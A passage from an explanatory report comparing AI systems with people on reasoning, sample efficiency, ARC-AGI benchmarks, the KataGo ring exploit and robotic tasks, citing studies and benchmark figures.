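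Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run as much code as they liked. GPT-5.4 then solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. It often did so by writing a Python program that produced the obscure code. Its results in Brainfuck show how much each kind of help contributed:

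| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write Brainfuck, with up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| Write Brainfuck, testing it freely | 29 |
| Write programs that generate Brainfuck, testing them freely | 79 |

Weaker models needed more than a description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems on its own, 12 when Sharma and colleagues described the strategy to it, and 64 with ready-made helper code.

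These languages are both rare and deliberately awkward to use, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop from Python. Once models could test their code, awkwardness seems to have mattered more than rarity. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 GitHub projects tagged Brainfuck and only 125 tagged Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck.

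Familiar facts can also interfere with a task. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) swapped facts in football databases, such as a country's capital or a player's nationality, and had models answer questions from the tables. When the answer was in a single cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with true and altered facts. The altered facts lowered its score by 10 points when it had to connect several tables, and by 19 points when it also had to compare or order the records. The models answered without extended reasoning, which may have made the effect larger.

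### Familiar questions with one change

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "He is my son", and the listener has to realise that the surgeon is his mother. When the question was changed to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, several leading models in 2024 still answered "his mother". *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested many such changes and found that altering one phrase in an elementary problem could reduce the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by about 60%.

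In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant facts to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding irrelevant facts lowered o1-preview's accuracy by about 17 points and one small model's by about 65.

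In 2026 the best-known example was a question about a car wash. Somebody wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question 20 times, and it recommended walking every time. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised its score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%, although they added no facts.

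*The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance to find out what was misleading the models. It measured how strongly seven models favoured "walk" over "drive" as an immediate answer. Six preferred walking however the question was phrased, by average odds of between about 9 to 1 and a million to 1. As the distance grew, their preference for walking declined along nearly the same curve as in a question about visiting a coffee shop. The car wash shifted the whole curve towards driving, so the need for the car had some effect on the models' answers. But the distance could outweigh that need, which should have settled the question at any distance.

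The remedy often failed in longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right 100 times out of 100 when given only the instructions to set out the situation and task. When the same instructions were included in two longer prompts, it was right six times out of 20 with one and never with the other. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, published in July 2026, still has examples of Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk.

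Asking a model one question 100 times measures how reliably it answers that question, which is a very small part of common sense. Developers can also train models on a question once it is famous, so a right answer from a newer model would be weak evidence that the underlying fault has gone. A new question with the same structure would be a better test.

### How to pass a common-sense test without common sense

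Pairs of nearly identical sentences were once the standard test of common sense in machines. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in 1972. Levesque expected a machine would need to know about objects and containers to choose correctly, since the grammar is the same in both sentences.

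By 2019, language models correctly identified what a pronoun referred to in about 90% of test sentences, close to the human score, while still making elementary mistakes elsewhere. One reason for the high score was that some sentences contained a clue. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can choose the lions without working out who ate whom, because "predators" appears near "lions" more often than near "zebras" in ordinary text.

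WinoGrande (2019) tried to remove these clues. It collected about 44,000 problems from online workers, then used a simple program to find and discard those whose answers word associations gave away. People scored 94% on the remaining problems, and the best model scored 79%. GPT-4 reached about 87% in 2023, so the filter delayed models' progress for only a few years.

Scoring the sentences in pairs is stricter, because a program that ignores the changed word and always chooses the trophy gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. Each pair is a controlled experiment, and scoring its sentences separately loses this control. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues scored models by pairs in 2021, much of the models' apparent common sense disappeared.

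The answer key can be wrong too. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks of common sense and social reasoning, and collected about ten answers to each question from a pool of 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88%, for simple ethical questions and lowest, at 45%, for judging whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark classed one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

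Participants answered on sliders, and converting slider positions into choices may have created some disagreements, but a 30-point gap is too large to dismiss. A model that scored 95% on these benchmarks would agree with the official answers far more often than people do, so it would be strange to treat that score as evidence of human-like common sense.

### Noise, texture and shape

Experiments on vision have better human data, because psychologists can show people and networks the same altered photographs. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues asked people to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as bear and bicycle, after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. People and networks did about equally well on clean photographs, but as the researchers added random grain, the networks' accuracy fell much faster than people's.

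Networks trained on photographs with one kind of grain outperformed people on that kind. But a network trained on photographs covered in scattered black and white dots did badly with ordinary grey grain, although the two look much alike to a person. People, unlike the networks, could cope with distortions they had hardly ever seen.

A second experiment, published in 2019, tested whether people and networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. The researchers took a picture of a cat and gave it the skin of an elephant. People nearly always called it a cat, while a standard network labeled it an elephant. Across all the pictures where the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and the network 22%. Texture is a good cue in ordinary photographs, where things with elephant skin are elephants, so training did not push the network to rely on shape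 instead.

The team then retrained the network on photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The same design chose shape 81% of the time, so the training pictures had caused most of the difference. In 2023 a very large network from Google chose shape 87% of the time without training on such pictures.

Language models that accept images fall in between. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's preference for shape from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the question. A network's output on these pictures therefore depends partly on what it is asked, and people may similarly assume that they are being asked about shape.

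Larger training sets have removed much of the difference in accuracy between networks and people on distorted photographs, but the two still tend to make mistakes on different pictures. The counting and path-tracing failures in newer tests are probably a separate weakness, since those pictures are usually clear.

### More steps

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding discs makes the solution longer without changing the rules. If a model has the same chance p of getting each move right, its chance of a perfect solution of m moves is pᵐ.

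| Accuracy per move | 3 discs (7 moves) | 7 discs (127 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 88% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A sharp fall in the score can therefore come from a tiny, constant rate of error.

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did well on small versions but solved none beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. The paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, called the failure on larger versions a complete collapse, and many commentators took it as proof that models can't really reason.

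Margondai and colleagues note that the collapse is contested. Alex Lawsen replied within days that the design was at fault. The models had to write out every move, and 15 discs need 32,767 moves. At five to ten tokens a move, a full answer takes 160,000 to 330,000 tokens, but Claude's limit was 64,000. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution, and Apple's scoring counted them as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, models could write it.

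The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the versions it covers. The objection about space is weaker, because models were failing at around ten discs, where the full list of 1,023 moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. They may have run short of space by working through the moves before listing them, or made one slip in the list, as most people would. Either way, the result is much better evidence of trouble with long, exact copying than of being unable to find the method.

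Apple's data also show that length wasn't the only cause of failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. The tower is a standard exercise in programming courses, so familiarity may explain the difference.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length, each one to 100 digits long, and to write only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. A version of Gemini that could run code did much better, usually by writing a few lines of Python.

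Some failures are too sudden to be explained by a constant risk of error at each step. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested small, older models, GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of up to four algebra steps and none of five or more. If each step had carried the same risk, its score would have declined gradually, so it must have reached some other limit. Length stops mattering when a model finds a shortcut. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add as many as 300 copies of the same number, it multiplied instead and was always right.

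As METR's tasks get longer, people's success rate falls more gradually than models' does. Recent models' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is about 0.2 times their 50% horizon. Mineault and colleagues put the ratio for people at only 0.04. On a curve like METR's, these ratios imply that models have about a 12% chance of success on tasks ten times as long as their 50% horizon, while people have about a 27% chance on tasks ten times as long as theirs. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the chance would be 0.1% for both.

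Mineault and colleagues attribute the human advantage to noticing when something has gone wrong and changing course. That is plausible, but a group of people with differing skills would produce a similar curve even if none of them did this. If some are experts who can do nearly all the tasks and others are not, the group's average will decline slowly no matter how long the tasks become.

### Where people make the same mistakes

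People also answer a familiar question instead of the one they are asked. In a 1981 experiment, about 80% of participants said "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they knew that the ark was Noah's. French researchers told 97 schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six of the children calculated an answer from the numbers, a more extreme form of the kiwi mistake.

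Beliefs also interfere with people's logic. Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but that conclusion is true, and many people accept the argument. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. This effect is therefore poor evidence of a difference between people and machines.

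Wu and colleagues had no human results for base nine, but they expected that people in a hurry would also do worse in an unfamiliar base and could recover if they had time to work it out. Models can now recover in a similar way on many written tasks. Reasoning at length removed most of o1's trouble with rare versions, and running code made obscure languages manageable. Extra reasoning has helped far less with pictures, including those in *Humanity's First Exam*.

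## How much experience people and machines need

GPT-4 saw far more arithmetic in training than any person will in a lifetime, yet it needed worked examples before it could add reliably in base nine. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level. Most researchers assume that people are much more sample-efficient than machines, which is roughly right for language. It was also true for games and puzzles until a few years ago, but is now much less clear for them.

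### A child's share of words

Margondai and colleagues cite research that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13, which averages out to at most about 21,000 a day. They say language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes models as typically training on trillions of words, which puts the ratio at or above the top of that range. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words.

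The ratio doesn't prove that a model needs all that text to learn what a child learns. Developers use trillions of words because more text makes a better product, one that can also answer questions about tax law and write code in dozens of programming languages. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it can do.

Every year since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have trained a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a harder track. The organisers then test the model, mainly on grammar. A typical question pairs a correct sentence with a faulty one ("the keys are here", "the keys is here"), and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. On the main test of this kind, people choose the sentence labelled correct about 89% of the time.

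The 2023 winner of the BabyLM competition, a University of Oslo model trained on no more than 100 million words, averaged slightly higher across the competition's tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens. The tests leaned heavily towards grammar, so the result is limited evidence that a small amount of text is enough. The Oslo group's 2024 model scored about 86% on the main grammar test but only 58% on a test of basic knowledge about objects, people and places, where guessing would give 50%. The same design still scored 81% on grammar when trained on 10 million words.

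The winning models also went over the same text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computing power generally scored higher, so entrants were partly making up for having less data with extra processing. The rules have since limited training to ten passes.

Training models more as children learn has helped surprisingly little. In 2023 many BabyLM entrants gave their models simple text before complicated text, mostly without success. In 2024 no entrant who trained a model on pictures as well as words beat the organisers' baselines. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which keeps both word limits and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

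A machine can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But it can't learn much of what a child knows about the world from that amount of text, presumably because children get a lot of that knowledge by looking at things and handling them. Training a machine on a trillion words seems to be a fairly effective substitute for that experience, though a wasteful one.

### Two hours of Atari

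Video games give a cleaner comparison because researchers can measure a player's experience in hours. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The table compares it with later programs and with the professional games tester who set the human baseline.

| Player | Experience of each game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Games tester | About 2 hours | Human baseline |
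| DQN (2015) | 38 days | At least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games |
| Agent57 (2020) | Up to about 40 years | Above the human baseline on all 57 games |
| MEME (2022) | About 75 days | Above the human baseline on all 57 games |
| EfficientZero (2021) | About 2 hours | Median score 9% above the human baseline on 26 games |

EfficientZero needed so little play partly because it learned to predict what would happen after each action and used those predictions to plan. Within six years of DQN, a machine could match people on many of these games with the same amount of play. But it did a lot of extra computing between moves, and the 26 games did not include some of the hardest.

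Much of people's speed in a new game comes from what they learned elsewhere. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues made a simple platform game with ladders, keys and spikes, then redrew it so that players couldn't recognise any of them. The rules stayed the same, but the time people took to finish rose from about two minutes to more than 20. The change made little difference to a program that learned by trial and error, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects to draw on.

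Sample efficiency hardly matters when a computer can simulate a task exactly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish 182,500. AlphaZero learned much less from each game than a person does, but it could play games far faster. Its simulated games had the same rules as real chess, so what it learned also applied against other opponents.

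Few tasks can be simulated accurately enough for a program to learn them through simulated practice. A simulated customer may not behave like a real one, so a program that learns to handle simulated customers may not do as well with real customers. Cloth and clutter are also hard to simulate, which is one reason robots are short of training data.

### Learning a new rule from a few examples

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that a high score at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if a system can reach it through enough practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, and released a set of puzzles to do it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to extend every blue line until it hits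 something red. Since every puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers shouldn't help.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format but combined several rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the controls and the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

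The score for a level depends on how many actions the player took:

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the machine needed. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (A machine can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a game.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, finishing only the first level, as efficiently as a person, earns one-fifteenth of the marks, or 6.7%. The best model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.5% overall, so models were failing even at the introductory levels.

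| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Average success of people | 64% | About 53% | 42% |
| Early machine score | About 20% | Under 5% | 0.5% |
| Machines ahead of the average person | December 2024 | December 2025 | By September 2026 |
| Best machine score found | 97.5% | 91% | 100% |

The first version therefore lasted five years, the second nine months and the third about six months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 97.5%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the other two scores in the bottom row. GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 100%.

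The human row may seem to conflict with ARC Prize's description of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by people. That description means that at least two people solved each puzzle or game. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, reports that nine or ten people tried a typical ARC-AGI-2 test puzzle and about 4.8 solved it, which is 53% at most. For the newest version, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, and people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts. Only two of 14 people finished the game bp35. ARC Prize scores models on the private games, which are harder.

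These averages probably understate what people can do, because participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, which gave them a reason to abandon a hard puzzle and try another. Even so, the averages show that ARC Prize's usual description, "easy for humans", overstates how easy the puzzles are.

Whether machines cost less than people depends on the system and the test. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 was scoring 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 a puzzle. The human participants earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus an attendance fee that works out at about $4 an attempt. ARC Prize (2025) lists a system built on Gemini 3 Pro that scored slightly higher, at 54%, but cost about $30 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, machines still cost more than people. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on GPT-6 Astra's best run through 55 games, or $342 a game. People cost about $13 an attempt, or roughly $35 for each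 finished game at their success rate on the public set.

### Whether the machines really learned from a few examples

Part of the rapid progress on the first two versions of ARC came from practice on similar puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering for colours, although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours or that the puzzle came from ARC. A developer can also have a model invent millions of such puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successes. The test puzzles are then new to the model but of a familiar kind, like a new crossword for someone who solves them regularly. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, but can't tell how much it raised the scores.

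Some much smaller systems solve puzzles without first training on large amounts of text. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. CompressARC trains a new network of 76,000 weights on each puzzle alone, in effect looking for the shortest description of the examples. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, spending about 20 minutes on each. These scores are well below people's, but they show that a network can learn something from three or four examples without extensive prior training.

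The strongest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, because its private games were designed to differ from the public ones. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to win. Once Astra had worked out a game's rules, it wrote them in its own compact notation and used that to plan.

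Still, the number of actions doesn't measure how much thinking goes into each one. A model can generate thousands of words of reasoning before pressing a key, while people had about ten minutes a game. A developer could also have trained a model on home-made games in the same style, and the score wouldn't show it. Even so, machines can now learn a new rule without thousands of tries in small, predictable worlds like these.

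### What millions of games of Go left out

A machine with vast experience can also miss something that a beginner would notice. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned from tens of millions of games against itself and plays far better than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program just to beat it. Amateurs could beat this second program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

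A player captures a group of stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo kept playing elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick from the program's games. In early 2023, without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player.

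KataGo had hardly ever met this situation because it trained only against copies of itself, which wouldn't play that way. Millions more games of the same kind would have added very little. A person who understands capture can apply it to a ring of stones as easily as to any other shape, but KataGo had apparently learned something narrower than the general principle.

Repairs have been disappointing. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three, training a new attacker against each.

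| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Training against one attacker after another | 81% |
| Using a different type of network | 78% |

The repairs stopped some of the old attacks, but most of the successful new ones were variations on the ring. People may have comparable blind spots. The attackers could look for KataGo's by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of it, but nobody has been able to do that with a human champion.

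### Is the comparison fair?

Evolution did some of the learning before a child is born, though the genome has room for only a small part of what an adult knows. A better-known objection concerns everything children take in besides words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That gives

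16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or more than 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model of the time. On this count, the child is the one with more data.

The byte counts are correct, but a byte of vision teaches less than a byte of text. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives more than a billion bytes and learns almost nothing. Children born blind also learn to talk, usually with little delay, so visual data can't be essential for language, though it may well be essential for judging distances or catching a ball.

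Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience. Their 2024 study used 61 hours of video from a camera on a child's head, about 1% of the child's waking hours, and the words people said nearby. When given a word and four pictures, the network picked the matching picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network understood far less than a two-year-old does, but the result suggests that ordinary learning methods can learn the meanings of some words from a fairly small amount of the right kind of data.

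The other objection is that researchers compare the wrong things, because training a model resembles a whole education. A trained model usually learns a new task from its prompt, where it can need very few examples. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate it nearly as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the translated sentences and very little from the grammatical explanations. By this measure, a trained model needs about as many examples as a person does, at least for written tasks that resemble something it already knows.

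### Training once and learning on the job

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't carry what it learns from a prompt into the next conversation unless software supplies notes from the last one. An employee who has spent six months in an office knows which client dislikes phone calls and which spreadsheet is out of date, but a model needs that information again in each new conversation.

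Developers could keep training a model while it is in use, but the same weights support many skills, and adjusting them for a new skill can damage the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones limits the damage but takes more computing. Mineault and colleagues list lifelong learning among the abilities AI researchers have explored least, and attribute such gaps to a lack of training data. For lifelong learning, the usual practice of releasing a model after one long training run seems at least as important a cause.

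Keeping a record of earlier work can make up for a lot of this. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it kept its earlier reasoning and a compressed history of the game, instead of only the notes it chose to carry forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first of six levels under the standard conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with both settings on. The model was already able to solve the levels, but under the standard conditions it kept losing track of what it had found out.

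*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which it has ruled out and which programs are worth reusing. It scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard with a single graphics card and without training its weights on the test games.

However, a written strategy doesn't always transfer. ARC Prize hired researchers to build supporting software around three of the public games, then tried it on the rest. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Notes are also limited to what a person or model can put into words. Six months of practice can improve someone's tennis serve without giving them a longer list of instructions.

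Machines have a large advantage in that developers can copy a trained model. Every medical student must learn anatomy from the beginning, but a model learns it once and can then answer questions in a million conversations at the same time. Even if the model needs 10,000 times as much reading as a person, it can still cost less per answer when the cost of training is spread over millions of answers.

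### What the amount of data explains

The amount of data explains the breadth of models' knowledge better than anything else. No person has time to read the medical literature, the tax code and the documentation for every popular programming language, and models trained on only about as many words as a child encounters learn grammar but not this knowledge. The amount of data also explains machines' strength at chess and Go, where simulation supplied more games than all human players could play in their lifetimes. A lack of data explains some weaknesses, such as a model's poor grasp of one company's habits, which hardly anybody has written down.

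The amount of experience explains much less about failures on familiar material. Nearly every model missed the word "data" in the Spelling Bee, and the Go program KataGo lost to an amateur. In both cases the learner had plenty of examples, but few that would have penalized the mistake. One attacker with a strange style exposed more about KataGo's play than its millions of games against itself had.

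## Robots and physical tasks

Go programs can practise almost without limit because a computer can simulate Go exactly. Nobody can simulate a cluttered kitchen that well, and robots are still poor at cleaning one. They may struggle because the task is physical and involves things that slip, spill and bend. It could also be because the task is open-ended and hardly anyone has recorded the movements involved. Machines do very well at several physical tasks that are not open-ended and have enough practice data.

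### Physical tasks that machines do better

A machine that assembles circuit boards can place tens of thousands of components an hour, each within a small fraction of a millimetre of its target, which is far beyond what any person can do. The components arrive on reels, all facing the same way, and every board stops in the same spot, so the machine can follow written rules. Most industrial robots still work from scripts or under remote control, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

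A machine can learn to race a drone even though nobody can write down how to do it. In June 2022 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich raced a drone called Swift against three champion pilots around a course of seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races, using only the camera and motion sensors it carried. The team had trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which they made more accurate with data from real flights. The course never changed, and opponents could interfere only by getting in the way.

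Table tennis adds an opponent who is trying to make the robot miss. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (2026), by Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, describes Ace, a robot arm that Sony AI built for the game. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second to within about 3 mm, and three more measure its spin. A network computes a new movement every 32 milliseconds. It learned to rally entirely in simulation, one shot at a time, from measurements with realistic errors added.

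In April 2025 Ace beat three of five elite amateurs and lost to both professionals it played. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports much better results against professionals a year later. These are the sessions with outside umpires:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% |
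| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% |

Each percentage comes from only a few matches. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Most opponents had never faced Ace, and people might learn to exploit patterns in its play, as an amateur did with KataGo. The one professional who came back for a second session did no better, but Sony was improving the robot in the meantime.

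In the 2025 matches, Ace won points by returning the ball consistently, while people won theirs with unusually fast shots and heavy spin. Some of Ace's advantage comes from its senses. It has nine views of the ball, and Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives its reaction delay as 20.2 milliseconds, against about 230 for elite players. Ace also doesn't have to balance on two legs. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that rallied with the former tennis champion in August 2026 until a high, looping ball made it fall on its back.

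Circuit boards, drone courses and table tennis all provide a fixed setting and a clear measure of success. Drone racing and table tennis can also be simulated well, because engineers know the equations for how a drone and a ball move through the air. Sony couldn't simulate a human opponent, so it couldn't train its table tennis robot, Ace, directly on winning. It rewarded particular kinds of return, and used shots from real matches to update the training for stronger players.

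These successes rule out the simplest physical explanation, that machines are bad at anything involving bodies and speed. But table tennis is unlike housework, because the ball is a single object of known size and weight, and the racket touches it for about a thousandth of a second. Factory work is more similar. Flexible cables are notoriously hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag. Yet Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug such cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. When they wrote in February 2026, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside an ordinary PC.

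### What the 12% figure measured

In a 2025 contest to perform household chores in simulation, the winning program fully completed 12.4% of its attempts and scored 26% with credit for partial success. The contest used 50 chores from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 based on surveys of what people want robots to do, and gave entrants 10,000 recorded demonstrations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that both the homes and the robots were simulated. However, the institute's summary of the report, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), describes this result as robots succeeding in only 12% of "real household tasks", and Margondai and colleagues repeat the phrase.

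The program's results varied widely around that average. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge*, the winning team's own account, says the program almost solved some tasks and failed all ten attempts at others. It usually failed because a task required one very precise step or a long sequence of steps without a mistake.

A simulated robot has no worn gears or overheating motors, so mechanical trouble can't explain the low score. The contest also shows that a simulator and a clear score aren't enough for a machine to do well. The length of the tasks is probably a large part of the problem. Stanford HAI reports a best success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test with much shorter tasks. If a chore had 19 steps and a robot completed each one at that rate, it would finish the chore about 12% of the time (0.894¹⁹).

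### Chores on real robots

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at them. An outsider had chosen the tasks, so the company couldn't pick ones that suited its robots. It trained its existing model further on each chore, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them.

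The robots did the gold-medal task in three categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They succeeded 52% of the time on average across the chores they attempted. They were slow. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robots took about five times as long as a person to use a key. The company also did not show that a robot trained on one lock could open another.

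Two gold-medal tasks were physically impossible for the robot. For example, its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. For the other chores, earlier training on robot data made a large difference. A model that had learned from pictures and text but not from robots never succeeded at any of them, even after the company gave it the same additional training.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, ran a much larger trial in September and October 2026. They tested five policies, which are programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. For one part of the trial, each policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded with the same robot in the same place, and then made 25 attempts. These are the success rates on one type of arm:

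| Task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | MolmoAct2 | LingBot-VLA v2 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a mug on a coaster | 100% | 12% | 56% | 48% | 0% |
| Put a towel in a basket | 96% | 56% | 100% | 36% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 80% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a marker in a holder | 76% | 76% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Close a laptop | 68% | 4% | 28% | 20% | 0% |

LingBot-VLA v2 opened the drawer every time but never got the marker into the holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but usually got the marker in. With 25 attempts each, these differences are too large to be luck, so one robot's failure is weak evidence that a task is hard for robots in general. Pass rates also leave out near misses. MolmoAct2 got the laptop at least nearly closed in 24 of its 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven.

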